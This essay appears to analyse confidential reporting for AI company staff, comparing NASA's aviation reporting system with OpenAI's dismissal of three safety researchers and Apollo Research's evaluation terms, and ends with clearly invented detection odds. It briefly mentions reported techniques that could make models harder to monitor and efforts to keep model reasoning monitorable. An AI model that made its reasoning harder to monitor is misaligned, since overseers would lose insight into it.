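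A report includes the sender's name and contact details so that NASA's analysts, many of them retired pilots or air traffic controllers, can call with questions. At least two analysts read each report. If they see an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or others who can fix it, without naming the source. They then date-stamp the part of the form with the sender's details, return it to the sender and keep no copy. Before a report enters the public database, they also remove names and other details that could identify the people or airline involved.

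The FAA cannot use a report to NASA as evidence in an enforcement case. If it learns of the mistake some other way, it can still record a violation, but it will normally waive the fine or suspension if the pilot can use the stamped slip to show that she reported the event within ten days. The mistake must have been inadvertent, and she must not have committed another recorded violation in the past five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with the names attached.

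The system works well for discovering that a problem exists and how it happens. As NASA warns, its counts cannot show how common the problem is. Nobody knows how many pilots had the same experience and did not report it. Pilots also have more reason to report a mistake that the FAA might have noticed than one it could not have seen. If reports of a confusing runway sign rise from 50 to 100 in a year, the sign may have become more dangerous, or an article in a pilots' magazine may have encouraged more people to report it. If the reports describe separate events, their number is still a minimum for how often the problem occurred.

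### Could AI companies have something similar?

In April 2024, OpenAI introduced an anonymous 24-hour Integrity Line for employees who would rather not go through a manager or the legal department. The company's own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible breaches of law or policy. An employee who trusts those teams can use the line safely, but has little reason to use it for a complaint about how the company treats people who complain.

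An outside body, perhaps METR or a university, could run a single confidential reporting line for several companies. It could remove names, pool the reports and publish the patterns. The United crew's near miss is a good argument for including more than one company, because developers cannot learn from each other's incidents if they don't hear about them.

The anonymity of aviation reports would be harder to copy. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, and many of them fly the same routes in the same aircraft. A report about how a frontier developer tested an unreleased model might come from a team of eight. Removing the author's name would do little to protect her, and removing all other identifying details might leave nothing useful. The outside body could wait to publish until it had similar reports from two companies, but this would delay an urgent warning.

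Pilots are also usually reporting their own mistakes, and the FAA offers them leniency in return. Many AI employees would be reporting their managers' decisions, using information they have promised to keep secret. The company's written promise not to discipline anyone for what they report to the line in good faith would serve the same purpose as the pilot's stamped slip. Without that promise, employees would have to guess what they may say to an outsider.

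### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which was investigating the attack from outside. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

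OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear rules on sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It did not connect the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face inquiry. The company later said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

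The researchers gave their side in an open letter to three of OpenAI's safety and advisory bodies, and in separate posts. Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. A guard then took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Korbak, Wang and Balesni add in the letter (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*) that the inquiry was unprecedented, that the company was writing its policies as it went along, and that Korbak had made every effort to follow them.

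Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its short-term interests.

Wang's case seems to have been about something else. She said the reason OpenAI gave was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had permission to use the account for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove her access, but it failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

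All three deny being the source for an article in The Information about techniques that could make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. They say the article damaged their efforts to persuade companies to limit such techniques.

OpenAI has not publicly identified the information, the organisation that received it or the rules each person broke. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. The letter mentions rumours about a board-level memo, which the researchers say nobody at OpenAI raised with them.

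The two accounts may be less contradictory than they look. Korbak could have told METR only what he honestly thought the inquiry required, and OpenAI could just as honestly have believed that he was not allowed to share some of it. An outsider cannot judge without seeing what he sent and the rules in force that summer. Companies often have legal reasons not to discuss former employees in detail, so OpenAI's silence is not good evidence that its case is weak. California's whistleblower protections generally do not cover disclosures to private groups, so the law gives little help in deciding who was right.

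The effect on colleagues does not depend on who was right. Because OpenAI has not published the offence, its remaining staff cannot be sure how to avoid it, and a cautious employee may decide to avoid evaluators altogether. Wang said this was the message to everyone still at the company, and Korbak and colleagues wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They are not neutral, but an anonymous staff survey could check their claims.

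The letter asks OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI could do this without revealing anything about the three cases. Useful guidance would cover which subjects staff may discuss with an approved evaluator, whom to ask when they are unsure, and what happens if they make an honest mistake.

### What Apollo can do with what staff say

In November OpenAI agreed terms with Apollo Research, which Balesni had helped found before joining OpenAI. Under those terms, OpenAI approves certain employees in advance to talk to Apollo's assessors. NPR reports that if anyone else approaches the assessors, they have to involve the company before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, but the company then learns whom they want to hear from.

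The attestation rule then applies to whatever staff say, so Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof before publishing it. Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that her team stopped a safety test after two days instead of five to keep to a launch date. Apollo might find the test's records and confirm how long it ran. Her remark would then have led Apollo to better evidence, and the rule would have kept little from readers.

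If she says instead that her colleagues no longer object to such cuts because their manager wears them down, there may be no record of it. Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm it. The manager might sincerely deny it, and whoever handled the request would learn that someone on a small team had complained about him, so Apollo might reasonably decide not to ask. The rule therefore interferes more with testimony about culture than with facts about tests.

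The Baker Panel could not have done its work on these terms, because it would have needed BP's confirmation to publish anything based only on its 700 interviews, including how much workers trusted their managers. The finding that Boeing employees doubted the company's reporting channel would likewise have needed Boeing's confirmation.

OpenAI is right that a single employee can be mistaken about another team's work. The two panels dealt with this by interviewing many people and publishing patterns instead of individual claims. OpenAI could let Apollo do the same by exempting anonymous totals. A sentence such as "nine of the 14 people we interviewed said they had seen a test cut short" would reveal no trade secret, and readers would understand that it described what people had said.

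Under the "meta-transparency" rights described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo can at least disclose a refusal by OpenAI. But readers would have trouble telling whether OpenAI refused because the statement was false, confidential or embarrassing.

The other route, independent proof, depends on how much Apollo has access to. In early December its head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access and said that discussions were continuing. If Meinke is right, Apollo will have fewer records to check what staff tell it, and will more often need OpenAI to confirm it.

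Other evaluators may not hear from staff at all. The terms that Transluce published for its own pilot do not mention interviews.

### The four steps in numbers

A rough calculation shows why combining staff knowledge with outside evaluation might help. The probabilities below are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured them at any company. Each is the chance that a serious problem makes it through one of the four steps of detection, assuming it made it through the earlier ones. Multiplying them gives the chance that someone with the power to act takes the problem seriously.

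| Route (invented odds) | Seen | Recognised | Reported | Heard | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees going public | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Embedded evaluators | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| Employees with a protected line to evaluators | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.15 |

In this example, employees see almost everything, but they have got used to much of it, and few are willing to risk their careers by going public. Evaluators see less but recognise more of what they see, and reporting is their job. A protected line triples employees' success rate, even though they see and recognise no more than before. More of them speak, and they are slightly more likely to be heard because an evaluator takes up the matter.

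Evaluators and the protected line do better together than either does alone. Evaluators fail on 81 percent of problems and the protected line fails on 85 percent. If those failures are independent, both fail on about 69 percent (0.81 × 0.85), so at least one succeeds on about 31 percent.

The two routes are unlikely to be fully independent. Both might end with the same executives, who on any given problem listen to everyone or to no one. The total would then be 29 percent. Suppose also that three in ten problems rest on a belief that staff and evaluators share, so that neither group recognises them, while the averages in the table stay the same. The total falls only slightly, to 27 percent, but those problems would stay hidden however many employees used the line, because only someone who did not hold the belief could find them.

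Fear could do as much damage. If staff concluded from the dismissals at OpenAI that talking to evaluators was dangerous, the chance that they would report a problem through the line might drop from 70 to 30 percent. If failures are independent, the combined total would then fall from 31 to 24 percent.

The table also assumes that employees report only what they already consider a problem, but an interviewer can ask for more. If staff described what they had seen and left the evaluator to decide whether it mattered, the chance for that single route would be 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 26 percent, compared with 15 percent for the protected line. Real interviews would fall short of 26 percent because people leave out what seems too ordinary to mention. An evaluator could get closer by asking an engineer to go through the last launch day by day, including the days when she thought nothing had happened.
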